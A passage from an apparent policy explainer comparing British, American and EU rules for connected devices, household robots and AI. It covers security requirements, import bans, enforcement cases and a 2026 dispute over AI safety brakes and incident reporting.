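The United Kingdom's rules for consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network have applied since 29 April 2024. A maker may not use a default password that is easy to guess or the same on every device. It must publish a contact for people who report security flaws and state how long it will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period, so a maker can comply by promising one month of updates, though customers can see the end date before they buy.

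The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules would not have prevented the DJI flaw, which was in the server's permission check, and they do not require a stop button, a safety envelope or a log of what the AI did.

Britain is still deciding how far to follow the EU on machinery. According to Gowling WLG, the government responded to a consultation on the subject in February 2026 and signalled significant changes. Perez found no binding AI statute in the United Kingdom as of July. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car drives itself, but the government plans to apply the Act fully only in the second half of 2027.

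### American labels, recalls and import restrictions

The United States has no general federal law on the security of household devices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for devices that meet security criteria. The label's lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025. Even a working label would mainly help careful buyers, because a maker of insecure television boxes can leave it off.

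AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* describes the American rules for household robots as a patchwork written for simpler machines. Perez also found no federal regime for stopping AI systems. The general duty to report dangerous products still applies to robots. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Car manufacturers have five working days to notify NHTSA after determining that a safety defect exists. A separate NHTSA order requires companies to report serious crashes of automated cars.

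American law is stricter about where devices come from. A Commerce Department rule bars the sale of passenger cars containing certain connectivity or automated driving software made by companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. In December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment it considers a security risk. New models of listed equipment generally cannot receive the authorisation needed for sale, but people may keep using the drones they own. The list already included telecommunications and surveillance equipment from companies such as Huawei and Hikvision.

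Like the EU's funding ban on Chinese inverters, these restrictions do little against a faulty model or an intruder on a domestic company's server. The EU's rules on safe design apply wherever a product comes from, so they address more causes of loss of control.

### Where authorities have acted

Most enforcement against the companies behind such devices has been American. In 2023, Ring, Amazon's home camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that poor security had let hackers take over customers' cameras. In 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise, then a robotaxi company, $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Recalls and the restrictions on Waymo's motorway driving also show that authorities can act after the sale.

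In the EU, the high-risk AI rules, the new liability directive and most of the Machinery Regulation do not yet apply, so no one can have violated them yet. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is only a few weeks old, and no penalty under it is publicly known. No fine seems to have been published under the British security rules for connected devices either. European authorities have acted under older laws. In 2017, Germany's network regulator banned the talking doll Cayla because strangers nearby could listen through its unprotected Bluetooth connection.

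### The dispute over new duties

At a conference in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for new AI safety laws. According to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*, he wants AI agents to have "safety brakes" that users can activate, and AI providers to be legally required to report incidents. Smith said there were more safety rules for an oven than for AI. His comparison fits an agent on a phone, which often isn't covered by any physical product rule, better than an oven with built-in AI, which must also meet the oven rules.

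Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, warned at the same event that outside review must not slow companies so much that they fall behind people with malicious intentions. This is a serious objection to long reviews before release, especially for software that defends against attacks, but a much weaker one to Smith's two proposals. A company can install a brake while it develops an agent, and a report sent after an accident doesn't delay the release. Reports take staff time, and companies may fear that competitors or lawyers will use them, but a regulator could publish only the totals.

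Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said that companies spend too little time testing their models because competition is so intense. She added that the EU had asked all major AI companies what safety and security measures they had in place. If competition is the problem, a legal duty to test that applies to every company can help, because a company that tests for another month would not fall behind rivals that must do the same.

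Machinery makers are in a similar dispute over existing rules. In January 2026, CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, signed by several industry associations, asked the EU to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposes an industry proposal to align the rules' start date with the Cyber Resilience Act's, 11 December 2027, and to postpone outside assessment of self-evolving AI until at least two years after official guidance is ready. A common cybersecurity date would spare companies from adapting their products twice within eleven months, but connected machines would lack the new protection during those months. The omnibus did not grant the delay, and Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* advises manufacturers to prepare for 20 January 2027, even though the detailed AI requirements are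 still to come.
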